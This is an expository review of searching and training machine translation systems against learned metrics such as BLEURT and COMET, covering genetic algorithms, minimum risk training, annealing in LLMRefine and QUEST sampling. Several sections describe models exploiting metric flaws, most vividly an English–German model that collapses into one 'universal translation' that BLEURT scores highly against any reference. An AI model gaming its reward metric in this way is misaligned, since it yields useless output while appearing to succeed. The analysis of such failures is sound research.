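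Whether the genetic algorithm improved the translations also depends on which metric one trusts as a check. Jon and Bojar put more weight on UniTE, partly because a different team from COMET's developed it. But UniTE and COMET both start from the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa, and Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found that metrics which share a language model tend to rise and fall together during training. BLEURT is therefore probably the more independent check on an objective that is largely COMET, and it fell from 0.726 with reranking to 0.717 with the genetic algorithm. Without human ratings of these sentences, it is hard to say that the evolved translations were better.

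Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023), in *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, repeated the experiment with newer metrics. Their objective was a weighted sum of COMET, reference-free COMET, BLEU and chrF, and they tried nine sets of weights with the 2020 versions of COMET and again with the 2022 versions. The table shows the results when COMET and reference-free COMET had equal weight and BLEU and chrF had none. Each test set again has 150 sentences.

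| Test set and objective | BLEU | BLEURT | UniTE | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, no search | 30.1 | 0.707 | 0.301 | 0% |
| 2018, COMET versions of 2020 | 25.1 | 0.705 | 0.372 | 86% |
| 2018, COMET versions of 2022 | 31.7 | 0.731 | 0.406 | 57% |
| 2022, no search | 44.9 | 0.785 | 0.540 | 0% |
| 2022, COMET versions of 2020 | 36.4 | 0.771 | 0.574 | 77% |
| 2022, COMET versions of 2022 | 43.6 | 0.800 | 0.612 | 46% |

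BLEURT fell on both test sets with the older metrics and rose with the newer ones. Jon and colleagues suggest that the 2022 versions are better at penalising invented content and unexpected words. This is encouraging because it means developers can make a metric harder to exploit. However, the experiment did not include reranking with the 2022 metrics, so some or all of the gain may come from choosing better among the starting translations rather than from the new sentences.

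The researchers entered the method in the 2023 WMT contest. For English–Czech, 21.7 per cent of the submitted sentences were new, and COMET rose from 88.3 for the better of the two original systems to 90.8. For Czech–Ukrainian, 35.1 per cent were new and COMET rose from 88.0 to 90.9, while BLEU fell from 30.2 to 29.5. COMET was part of the objective, so its rise was almost guaranteed. Human evaluators scored the modified outputs slightly higher for both language pairs, according to Jon, but the differences were not significant.

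### BLEURT as a training reward

A developer can use the metric to retrain the translation model instead of running a new search for each sentence. The retrained model produces higher-scoring translations directly, and running it takes no more compute than before.

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained models this way with BLEURT. For each source sentence the model produces ten candidates by beam search, and BLEURT compares them with the human reference. If s is the model's own score for a candidate and R is BLEURT's, the training loss is

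L = max(0, α(R(best) − R(worst)) − s(best) + s(worst)),

where "best" and "worst" are the candidates that BLEURT scores highest and lowest. The loss is zero once the model scores the best candidate above the worst by a margin proportional to the gap in BLEURT. Until then, training raises the model's score for the best candidate and lowers it for the worst. An earlier loss penalised the model's favourite candidate instead of the worst one. Shu and colleagues found that version unstable, because the favourite is sometimes a good translation, and pushing it down can bring a poorer one to the top.

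They trained on four languages, always translating into English.

| Language pair | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian–English | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian–English | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese–English | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

Shu and colleagues report the BLEURT gains as relative increases of 11 to 80 per cent, but this version of BLEURT has no meaningful zero, so percentages exaggerate the change. Scores for individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48, so the gains range from 0.02 to 0.14 standard deviations. The Japanese–English model lost eight BLEU points, and its translations differed from the original model's by 12.3 tokens on average, in sentences of about 26 words.

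To test whether the changes were improvements, the researchers had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare translations from the BLEURT-trained model and the original model for three of the language pairs. Three workers judged each of 50 comparisons per language pair, mostly by reading the human reference, since few knew the source language. The next table gives the combined majority verdicts.

| Criterion | BLEURT-trained model better | Tie | Original better |
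|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (right meaning) | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Coverage (nothing missing) | 23% | 60% | 17% |

The BLEURT-trained model came out ahead in every language only on coverage. Its combined coverage result was roughly 35 wins and 26 losses, and chance would produce a gap that large about 30 per cent of the time. A model trained on a smoothed form of BLEU did better against the original on adequacy, winning 26 per cent of comparisons and losing 16 per cent, but it lost narrowly when workers compared it directly with the BLEURT-trained model. The evidence that BLEURT training improves adequacy is therefore weak.

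The study is more convincing as evidence that optimizing for BLEURT did no serious harm. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 while smoothed BLEU fell. They judged 25 of them better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. BLEU fell by eight points with no clear drop in the human ratings, which is another reason not to treat a fall in BLEU as a reliable sign of worse translations. They also noticed that changing only a rare surname could change BLEURT's score substantially.

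### How minimum risk training works

Yan and colleagues tested BLEURT and several other metrics as training objectives, and in some cases training with BLEURT destroyed the translation model. They first trained ordinary translation models between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, in both directions. They then continued with minimum risk training, which lowers the expected cost

Σ P(ŷ | x) × Δ(ŷ, y),

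where x is the source, y the human reference, ŷ a candidate translation, P its probability under the model and Δ its cost, which is low when the metric's score is high. The sum covers every possible translation, so in practice the program uses a small set of candidates, in this case 12 from beam search.

Suppose we rescale the candidates' probabilities so that they add up to 1, and call the rescaled value q. The training signal on each candidate's log-probability is then proportional to

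q × (its score − the average score), with the average weighted by q.

Candidates that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. The signal is also stronger for candidates that are already likely under the model, so a mistake can reinforce itself. In this invented example, the third candidate is unrelated to the source, but the metric overrates it.

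| Candidate | Score | Early q | Early signal | Later q | Later signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate translation | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.009 | 0.60 | −0.016 |
| Good translation | 0.76 | 0.29 | +0.008 | 0.30 | +0.004 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.87 | 0.01 | +0.001 | 0.10 | +0.012 |

At first the good translation gains most, and the model improves. Once the unrelated sentence reaches a probability of 0.1, its signal is about nine times as strong as before and three times as strong as the good translation's. Because the model uses the same parameters for every source sentence, a sentence that becomes more likely for one source can also become more likely for others.

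### One sentence for every source

The model trained with BLEURT as the objective for English–German stopped translating. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced one German sentence 689 times and a nearly identical one 386 times, together more than a third of its output. The sentence praises a hotel's location and helpful staff, and contains "hilfehilfsbereit", which is not a German word. This is consistent with Jon's later remark about BLEURT and non-existent words.

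Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation, because BLEURT scores it highly against any reference. The sentence scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a" and 0.83 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. For comparison, the same version of BLEURT gave the ordinary translations in Jon and Bojar's experiment an average of 0.71 against their proper references.

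The table shows how each metric had changed for English–German by the time the objective peaked. A fall of more than 100 per cent means a positive score became negative.

| Metric | BLEURT as objective | COMET as objective |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | +2% |
| COMET | −435% | +13% |
| UniTE, with reference only | −423% | +11% |
| BERTScore | −107% | −3% |
| BLEU | −100% | −15% |

This model had the highest BLEURT score of the run, so a developer who used BLEURT both to train the model and to choose when to stop would have picked it. Checking any of the other metrics would have revealed the failure at once. Before the collapse, the same training had raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, with some loss of BLEU and BERTScore, so stopping early would have avoided it.

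The same thing happened for English–Chinese, and other metrics also fell significantly for English–Finnish. But in all three directions into English, training with BLEURT also raised COMET and UniTE. This probably explains much of the difference from Shu and colleagues, who only translated into English, though they also used a different version of BLEURT and a different loss. BLEURT peaked after 100 to 550 training steps in the directions into English, but kept rising for 5,750 steps for English–German, most likely because the model had found a flaw it could keep exploiting.

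### Why universal translations exist

One of the two causes Yan and colleagues propose is the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews that say nearly the same thing, so the translation model learned to write such sentences easily. BLEURT's training data comes partly from translation corpora, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this bias, perhaps amplified by artificially generated examples, made BLEURT score the same sentences too highly.

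The corpus explains well why the model wrote about hotels, but less well why BLEURT gives that sentence 0.87 against "123". The collapse also occurred in English–Chinese, with a different corpus, so hotel reviews cannot fully explain it. A direct test would be to retrain BLEURT without the repetitive examples and see whether its universal translations disappear, but Yan and colleagues did not do this.

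The other proposed cause is how a metric computes its score, but their evidence for this concerns BARTScore, not BLEURT. BARTScore rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns it, which tends to favour text that is easy to generate. A German–English model trained on BARTScore produced a sentence consisting of "Mallorca!" repeated 141 times. A model trained on another variant of BARTScore learned a suffix it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. This explanation does not apply to BLEURT, which predicts a human rating instead.

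### Holding the model to the reference's words

BLEURT gives one score for a whole sentence, so Yan and colleagues added a loss that depends on each token, the negative log-likelihood used in ordinary training. For each token of the human reference, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. A model that writes about hotels regardless of the source gives the reference's tokens tiny probabilities, so its loss is high on almost every token.

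The combined loss is

L = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (token loss).

As the share of the token loss grew, the other metrics fell less and less, until they no longer fell at all. Results for English–German were best with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level and the learned metrics rose. The token loss made training more stable, but BLEURT, COMET and UniTE gained less than they did under pure minimum risk training just before it collapsed.

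Training on two metrics at once also prevented the collapse. Adding BERTScore, which compares individual words, to BLEURT kept the word-based metrics nearly stable and raised COMET and UniTE. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5 per cent, slightly more than training on COMET alone.

Yan and colleagues checked for repeated sentences by measuring the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every output is different. For 3,003 sentences, the maximum is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55 bits.

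| Output | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Human references | 11.55 |
| Model trained on BLEURT alone | 6.58 |
| Model trained on BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
| Model trained on BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |

An entropy of 6.58 bits corresponds to about 96 equally common sentences. Both combinations brought entropy back to its maximum, so the mass repetition had gone. This does not show that the translations were good, since 3,003 different bad sentences would have the same entropy. The rise in UniTE scores is better evidence, but UniTE is closely related to COMET, so it is a weak check on the second combination. Yan and colleagues did not collect human ratings.

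### Searching each sentence or training the model

Training against BLEURT revealed a failure that had not appeared when Freitag and colleagues used the metric to select English–German translations from a pool. The failure is a universal translation, which scores above 0.8 against almost any reference. Such a translation would very likely have won in any pool that contained it. The untrained model was very unlikely to write one, but training removes that protection.

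Training used real human references throughout, and BLEURT still scored the hotel sentence highly against them, so pseudo-references did not cause the collapse. Better references can help a search when the metric uses them properly, as COMET seems to have done in Jon and Bojar's experiment, but they don't fix a metric that partly ignores them.

Failures are also easier to notice in a trained model than in a genetic algorithm. A trained model exploits the metric in the same way for every source, so counting duplicate outputs is enough to reveal a universal translation. A genetic algorithm starts afresh on each sentence and exploits the metric differently each time, for example with a made-up name or a misspelt legal term, so someone has to compare each output with its source to catch the error. However, a bad search result affects only one sentence, whereas a badly trained model has to be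 replaced.

For any large volume of text, training against the metric takes less computation than searching sentence by sentence. Yan and colleagues make this point about MBR decoding, which repeats its extra work for every sentence, and it applies even more strongly to a search that takes 48 minutes per sentence. Per-sentence search makes more sense as a way to test a metric before anyone trains on it. Jon and Bojar suggest using the bad translations it finds as negative examples when training the metric.

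It is uncertain how well more recent metrics would withstand evolutionary search. COMET's 2020 and 2022 versions belong to one family, so comparing them provides little evidence about MetricX-25 or a large language model prompted for a score. The 2025 WMT analysis of tuned systems gives only indirect evidence that over-optimisation is still a problem. A prompted language model would probably not give a high score to a hotel review in place of a news sentence, but it may have subtler flaws that 300 generations of editing would find.

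## Experiments comparing hill climbing with simulated annealing

A fair test of an acceptance rule changes the rule and keeps the objective, the edits and the amount of computation the same. Jon and Bojar's experiments with a genetic algorithm are not such a test, because they never varied how often worse translations survive. Two groups of experiments come closer. In the first, from 2019 and 2020, programs edited sentences a word or a phrase at a time to raise a hand-built score. In the second, called LLMRefine, a language model rewrote whole translations and a learned error model scored them. Neither group used BLEURT as the objective, so they provide only indirect evidence about searching with it.

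### Paraphrasing one word at a time

*Unsupervised Paraphrasing by Simulated Annealing* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that starts from the sentence to be paraphrased and makes 100 attempts to change it. Each attempt picks a random position and replaces, inserts or deletes one word. For a new word, the program samples from all the words of the original sentence and the 50 words that fit best at that position according to two language models. Including the original words lets the program restore a rare name it has deleted.

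The objective multiplies three factors:

- *Meaning.* The program finds the closest match in the paraphrase for each keyword of the original, takes the similarity of the worst-matched keyword and raises it to the eighth power. It then multiplies this by the similarity of the two sentences as wholes.
- *Difference.* This is 1 minus the BLEU score between the paraphrase and the original.
- *Fluency.* This is the probability that a language model gives the paraphrase.

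The keyword score raises the worst keyword's similarity to the eighth power, so a drop in similarity from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score to 0.43. When replacing a phrase takes two edits, the first can therefore remove most of the score, and hill climbing would reject it and never reach the second.

The search starts from the original sentence, which scores zero because its BLEU score against itself is 1. Almost any first edit raises the score, so even hill climbing will accept a clumsy one. It can then undo that edit only through changes that raise the score further.

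The search temperature starts at 0.03 and falls linearly to zero. The program accepts a 0.02 drop in score about half the time at first, and about a quarter of the time halfway through the run. It returns the highest-scoring text it has seen. These temperatures probably apply only to a rescaled version of the objective. As printed, the fluency factor multiplies the probabilities of all the words, which would give far less than one in a million for a ten-word question. Every drop would then be negligible next to 0.03, and the program would accept almost any change.

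Liu and colleagues' simulated annealing program scored 12.41 on iBLEU on 2,000 questions from the website Quora. The score fell to 10.56 when they held the temperature at 0.03 throughout. This is evidence that cooling helps, but it doesn't show how annealing compares with hill climbing. The test also put a constant temperature at a disadvantage, because they had chosen 0.03 as the best starting temperature for cooling. A constant 0.015, the schedule's average, might have done better. In Boese and Kahng's neural network experiment, finding the right range of temperatures mattered more than cooling.

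They varied the starting temperature from 0, which is equivalent to hill climbing, to 0.21. They report that annealing did much better than hill climbing and that very high temperatures also gave poor results. They plotted these scores without listing them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Part of annealing's advantage may come from iBLEU itself. Liu and colleagues point out that searching at a lower temperature makes fewer edits, which can raise ordinary BLEU, while iBLEU penalises closeness to the input and so favours a higher temperature. The two measures peaked at different starting temperatures. Annealing may therefore have beaten hill climbing partly by changing more words, whether or not the changes were good. Human raters could have settled this by comparing the two methods, but they compared annealing only with two other unsupervised methods, and preferred annealing to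 both.

### A better objective and a better starting text

*Unsupervised Text Generation by Learning from Search* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) kept the annealing rule but changed the models used with it. It used GPT-2 to score fluency and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to score meaning and propose words. With 50 steps instead of 100, iBLEU on Quora questions rose from 12.02 to 14.52. The test questions were not exactly the same, but this 2.5-point gain is larger than the 1.85 points that Liu and colleagues gained from cooling. Raters also scored the new paraphrases higher for coherence, at 4.48 out of 5 compared with 3.28.

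The starting text mattered too. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the paraphrases that annealing had produced, then ran annealing again from GPT-2's output instead of the original question. The second run reached 15.41. They didn't test hill climbing, but their results suggest that a developer whose search is stuck should try a better first draft before adjusting the temperature.

Simulated annealing can still lose the meaning of a sentence. In one output, the program turned "what is meant by british political conservatism?" into "what is meant by the british?", deleting the main phrase without finding a replacement. Scoring a correct paraphrase with the same objective would show whether the search or the objective caused the error.

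### Summaries, where hill climbing was enough

*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020) uses hill climbing to write headlines by selecting words from a news sentence. The program swaps a selected word for an unselected one and keeps the change if the score doesn't fall. The score combines fluency with similarity to the source sentence.

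The program restarts many times from random selections and keeps the best result. For a 10-word headline from a 30-word sentence, the settings used give 105 climbs of 300 proposals each, or 31,500 proposals, about 0.1 per cent of the 30 million possible headlines.

Because the number of headlines is fairly small, the researchers could also score every possible headline for sentences of up to 30 words and find the true optimum. This is rarely possible with text, and it let them count search errors directly. For source sentences of 25 to 30 words, hill climbing missed the best-scoring headline in only 3 per cent of cases.

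A single climb may still often get stuck. If every climb had the same chance of finding the optimum, a chance of 3.3 per cent would be enough for at least one of 105 climbs to find it 97 per cent of the time. The success may therefore come mostly from the restarts, which are practical here because the scoring models are small and selecting random words takes almost no computation.

The few search errors also did little harm. The optimal headline had a higher ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence shared with a human headline, in only 21 per cent of the cases where hill climbing missed it. A perfect search would have improved ROUGE-L for about 0.6 per cent of all the sentences in the comparison. The choice of objective mattered far more. Removing the similarity score lowered ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, from 27.5 to 25.2, and removing the fluency score lowered it to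 20.3. Schumann and colleagues did not try annealing, but it could have improved the results on this task by almost nothing.

### Simplification, with larger edits

*Iterative Edit-Based Unsupervised Sentence Simplification* (Kumar, Mou and colleagues, 2020) made the search easier by editing phrases. A parser divides the sentence into phrases. The program can then delete a phrase, move it, keep it and discard everything else, or replace its rarest word with a more common synonym. In the paper's example, it removes "according to a Seattle based reporter" in one edit.

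A program that can edit only one word at a time would need six deletions to do the same, and hill climbing would probably stop at the first because most of the intermediate sentences are ungrammatical.

The program also scores every available edit in each round and takes the best, so it doesn't depend on a random proposal happening to be good. On Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten for children, an edit had to raise the score by at least 25 per cent, which is stricter than ordinary hill climbing. Deleting and extracting phrases alone gave a SARI score of 26.07, and all four kinds of edit together gave 27.11. (SARI checks which words a system adds, deletes and keeps. The unedited sentences scored 2.82.)

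On WikiLarge, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, the rule for accepting an edit depended on its type. Deletions and moves still needed a 25 per cent gain in score, and extraction needed a fivefold gain, but a synonym substitution only had to keep the score above 80 per cent of its previous value. This is a form of threshold accepting, although Mou lists the method under hill climbing. Five such substitutions in a row could reduce the score to about a third of what it was, and the program returns the last sentence it reached, even if an earlier one scored higher.

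Kumar and colleagues explain that the lower threshold encourages the program to replace more words; its purpose was not to escape local optima. Each replacement must be more common than the word it replaces, so the program cannot cycle between the same words. These substitutions simplify the vocabulary, which the objective apparently did not reward enough. A developer who accepts worse scores for this reason is correcting the objective by hand, and could get a similar effect by giving simple words more weight in the score.

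Mou attributes the success of hill climbing on simplification to these carefully designed edits. Paraphrasing has neither such edits nor the small search space of the headline task, and its objective combines two conflicting goals, changing the wording and keeping the meaning. It is reasonable to expect annealing to help most there. But the tasks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove that the search space was the cause.

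### The error model and the reviser in LLMRefine

In LLMRefine, Google's PaLM 2 wrote the first translation and revised it. Xu and colleagues trained another copy of PaLM 2 as the error model, which lists a translation's errors without using a reference. The training data were human MQM annotations, with 17,185 examples for Chinese–English and 35,340 for English–German.

As a metric, the error model agreed with raters about which of two translations was better slightly more often than the researchers' reference-free version of BLEURT did (0.535 against 0.523 for Chinese–English, and 0.601 against 0.591 for English–German). It was much less accurate at locating errors. On news text, about 30 per cent of the characters it marked lay inside errors that people had marked, and it missed 69 per cent of the characters in human-marked errors for Chinese–English and 79 per cent for English–German.

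The error model's lists were still useful. In a test on translations from other systems, revisions based on them raised MetricX by an average of 2.8 points for Chinese–English and 2.2 for English–German (Xu and colleagues report MetricX on a scale where higher is better). Revisions based on errors marked by people scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher.

Missed errors matter more for the stopping rule, because the error model found errors in 465 of the 2,037 translations in the 2022 English–German test. The other 1,572 never entered the loop, so no acceptance rule could have improved them.

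### Working through the acceptance formula

The score s is minus the sum of the usual MQM weights, with a lower limit of −25. Xu and colleagues compare annealing with hill climbing and with the rule that takes every revision, which they call "always accept". Their annealing accepts a revision with probability

min(1, exp((s(new) − s(current)) / (nT))).

The temperature T starts at 0.8 and falls by 10 per cent after each round. The constant n was set to 4 after values from 1 to 10 were tried on older test data. In the first round nT is 3.2, so a revision with one extra minor error is accepted with probability exp(−1/3.2), or 0.73.

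| Revision | Change in score | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same error weights | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One more minor error | −1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| One more major error | −5 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The temperature never gets very low, so even in the tenth round the search accepts an additional minor error almost half the time. The published algorithm also returns the final translation rather than the best one it has seen. A run can therefore end on a translation that the error model scores below an earlier one, which cannot happen with hill climbing.

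These probabilities depend on how one reads the paper. It defines n below the formula as the maximum number of rounds, which was 10, but its description of the experiment treats n as a separate constant set to 4. With n at 10, a minor error would pass with probability 0.88 in the first round and 0.72 in the tenth, and a major one with probability 0.54 and 0.20. The scale of the score is also unclear. For one of their baselines, the researchers converted scores to a range from 0 to 100, on which a minor error lowers the score by 4 points. If the acceptance rule used that scale with n at 4, a minor error would pass with a probability of only 0.29 in the first round. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle both questions first, because the answers change the search considerably.

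### Results after five rounds

Xu and colleagues compared the three rules on translation, long answers to questions and summaries. The next table covers only the texts in which the error model found an error. Scores are MetricX for the translation rows and ROUGE-L for the last two rows, and higher is better for both.

| Test set | First draft | Always accept | Hill climbing | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
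| Chinese–English, 2022 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| English–German, 2022 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| English–German, 2023 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Long answers | 18.3 | 25.4 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| Summaries | 26.1 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Annealing came first on all six test sets. The paper reports that it beat hill climbing by 0.5 points for Chinese–English and 0.9 for English–German, which are the 2022 results. In 2023 the differences were 0.3 and 1.1. On the 2022 English–German set, annealing improved the first drafts by 2.0 points, nearly twice the 1.1 points from hill climbing. Most translations never entered the loop, so the advantage averaged over the complete 2022 test sets is only about 0.1 points for Chinese–English and 0.2 for English–German.

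Hill climbing did no better overall than accepting every revision ("always accept"). It scored higher on two of the four translation sets and lower on the other two, and its average was 0.1 points lower. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the reviser's proposals, not from rejecting revisions that the error model scored no higher. But the scores from "always accept" were less stable, usually peaking after one or two rounds and then fluctuating.

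Professional bilingual raters also compared the English–German translations after five rounds. They preferred annealing to hill climbing in 31 per cent of cases, preferred hill climbing in 22 per cent, and had no preference in 47 per cent. They preferred annealing to "always accept" in 38 per cent of cases and "always accept" in 24 per cent. If the raters saw all 465 translations, annealing had about 144 wins and 102 losses against hill climbing, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. Only one person rated each pair, but this is the best evidence here that annealing produced better translations. MetricX is a weaker check because it was probably trained on some of the same MQM ratings as the error model.

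### What else differed between the rules

The advantage cannot be attributed to accepting worse translations alone. In LLMRefine's annealing, T is also the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the reviser's outputs are. It fell from 0.8 in the first round to 0.52 in the fifth, but stayed at 0.8 in the other two searches. Later revisions in the annealing runs were therefore less random, which could have improved them regardless of the acceptance rule.

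The first round offers a partial check, because all three searches sampled at a temperature of 0.8. In that round, annealing was 0.4 points ahead of hill climbing on one translation set, 0.4 behind on another and 0.1 ahead on the other two. Its clear advantage appeared only in later rounds. Accepting a worse translation may have led to a better one a few steps later, but the change in sampling temperature could explain the advantage equally well.

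Annealing also accepts every revision that leaves the score unchanged, whereas hill climbing rejects them all. Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of annealing with a Chinese sentence about waiting an hour and a half for a meal, and every step before the last in their example is a tie of this kind.

| Step | Translation | Error model | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A meal had been waiting for an hour and a half. | −5 | 0.738 |
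| 2 | The first translation, with a comment on its error and a proposed correction | −5 | 0.692 |
| 3 | The meal had been waiting for an hour and a half | −5 | 0.781 |
| 4 | A meal waited an hour and a half. | −5 | 0.703 |
| 5 | A meal took an hour and a half to arrive. | 0 | 0.876 |

Hill climbing stayed at the first translation for five rounds. A version that accepts ties, like the headline-generation program of Schumann and colleagues, could have followed the whole path without accepting a lower score. Accepting a tie helps because the reviser then works from new wording and a new error list, whereas after a rejection it gets the same text and list again.

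Step 2 shows a clear metric error. The reviser returned a comment about the translation along with a new attempt, and no reader would accept that as a translation. But the error model gave it −5, the same score as the ordinary sentence before it. The search moved on, but a run that ended after this step would have returned the comment.

An experiment that isolated the acceptance rule would use the same sampling temperature for every search, let hill climbing accept ties, and return the best-scoring text from each search. It would also tune all the searches equally, whereas Xu and colleagues chose annealing's constant from ten values and left the other searches at a default setting.

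### BLEURT as an observer and as feedback

LLMRefine did not use BLEURT to decide which revisions to accept, but the BLEURT scores for the meal example give an idea of how the metric might behave as an objective. Along the path, the score drops once by 0.046 and later by 0.078. At a constant search temperature of 0.05, annealing would accept the first drop with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.21. If the reviser made the same proposals, about one run in twelve would follow the complete path. Hill climbing with BLEURT would reject step 2 and could continue only if the reviser produced a higher-scoring revision of the first translation.

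If most of annealing's advantage in LLMRefine came from accepting ties, it would not carry over to BLEURT, whose scores rarely tie.

In a separate one-step test, Xu and colleagues showed the reviser a score from the reference-free version of BLEURT and asked for a better translation. The table gives MetricX scores for the complete 2022 test sets.

| What the reviser received | Chinese–English | English–German |
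|---|---|---|
| No revision | 75.3 | 83.1 |
| A request to improve, without feedback | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| BLEURT's score | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| BLEURT's verdict on whether errors exist | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| The error model's score | 75.6 | 83.2 |
| The error model's list | 75.9 | 83.5 |

The English–German MetricX score fell from 83.1 to 80.0 when the prompt included BLEURT's score, but BLEURT probably did not cause the drop. The same request without any feedback lowered MetricX further, to 78.9. For the 465 translations with a detected error, that request barely changed MetricX, from 77.0 to 77.1, so the whole loss must have come from the other 1,572 translations, which fell by about 5.5 points on average. PaLM 2 was damaging good translations because the prompt told it to change them.

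Translations in which the error model detects no errors stay unchanged, which explains much of its lead in the table. BLEURT gives every translation a score, so a developer has to choose a threshold above which the program leaves the text unchanged. When the researchers set this threshold at 1.0 for English–German, most of the loss disappeared. Rejecting revisions that scored lower than the original could also have prevented the damage, but the one-step test kept every revision.

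The problem depends on which model revises the translations. When an open Mistral model replaced PaLM 2, asking it to improve the translations without feedback raised the English–German score from 0.779 to 0.801 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and giving it the error list raised the score to 0.812. A language model stronger than PaLM 2, which dates from 2023, might damage fewer good translations and get stuck less often, which could make the gap between hill climbing and annealing smaller than it was in LLMRefine.

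### Search methods compared on the same edits

Pan and colleagues' research on prompts provides a useful design for a cleaner comparison. They ran hill climbing, simulated annealing, two genetic algorithms, tabu search and harmony search with the same kinds of edit. Each algorithm could delete, add or swap phrases in a prompt, or have a language model paraphrase one. The objective was how accurately another language model answered a sample of questions when given the prompt.

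They single out harmony search, which builds each new prompt from segments of earlier good ones and occasionally edits a segment. They report that it performed better than other methods and needed significantly fewer calls to the language model. Combining segments of several good translations might work in a similar way, as it did in Jon and Bojar's crossover, but unlike a prompt, a translation has to remain faithful to its source.

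The objective in these experiments can also mislead a search. With a sample of 100 questions, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points. A search that tries hundreds of prompts on the same questions will favour prompts that happen to suit those questions. A comparison of search methods should therefore score the final prompts on new questions. Comparisons on translation should likewise have people rate the texts that each method returns.

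## Sampling in proportion to the metric instead of maximising it

The searches described so far all try to maximise the score. A program can instead draw texts at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to come up. Simulated annealing lowers its temperature to settle on one high-scoring text, whereas this kind of sampling keeps the temperature, usually written β, fixed. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to translation in *QUEST*. They argue that relying on a single top-scoring translation increases the chance of "gaming the metric", and that sampling several good ones avoids depending too heavily on noisy scores.

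### The distribution and the acceptance rule

If r(y) is the metric's score for a translation y, the program aims to draw y with probability

π(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(r/β) over every possible text. This is a Gibbs distribution. A very small β amounts to picking the maximum, and a very large one to ignoring the metric.

Nobody can calculate Z, because that would mean scoring every possible text. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the problem by comparing only two texts at a time, so that Z cancels. From the current text y it proposes a new text y′. If q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y, it accepts y′ with probability

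min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × q(y | y′)/q(y′ | y)).

If the program rejects y′, it counts y again as a sample. As the number of steps grows, each text's share of the samples approaches its probability under π, if the proposals can lead from any text to any other and do not force the program into a fixed cycle.

The exponential factor is the simulated annealing rule. The factor after it corrects for proposals that come up more often in one direction than in the other. Suppose two translations have the same score, but a language model proposes one of them twice as often. Without the correction, the program would hold that translation twice as often as the other. The correction makes the program accept moves to that translation only half the time, so it holds both equally often. LLMRefine's annealing lacks this correction, so its drafts would not follow the Gibbs distribution even at a constant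 temperature.

*Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) compares sampling sentences with and without the Metropolis–Hastings rule. A masked language model such as BERT predicts a missing word from the words around it, but its predictions may not fit any single distribution over sentences. In the paper's two-word example, the first word matches the second 99 per cent of the time, while the second takes no account of the first, and no distribution over pairs of words allows both. Sampling by replacing one word after another with the model's predictions gave poor sentences. Using the same predictions as proposals under the Metropolis–Hastings rule gave better ones, but required scoring the whole sentence at every step.

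### How QUEST proposes a new translation

QUEST starts from a translation written by a language model and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random position in the current translation, keeps everything before it and deletes the rest.
2. The language model writes a new ending.
3. The metric scores the result, and the program accepts or rejects it.

If the cut falls at the very start, the model writes an entirely new translation, so the program can reach any text the model can write. New endings are also far better proposals than single-token changes. In a test on one source text with 25,000 candidates, about half of the new endings raised the score, while single-token changes almost always lowered it.

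Suppose the current translation, "The committee turned down the plan", scores 0.80. The program cuts it after "committee", and the model continues with "rejected the plan", which lowers the score to 0.77. The model gives the old ending a probability of 0.10 and the new one 0.20. With β at 0.05, the acceptance probability is the product of three factors.

| Factor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
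| Drop in score | exp(−0.03/0.05) | 0.55 |
| Model's probabilities for the old and new endings | 0.10/0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of cutting at this point, from five words and from six | (1/5)/(1/6) | 1.20 |
| Acceptance probability | 0.55 × 0.50 × 1.20 | 0.33 |

The middle factor is larger for endings to which the model gives a low probability. If the new ending had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.20, that factor would be 100 and the program would certainly accept it.

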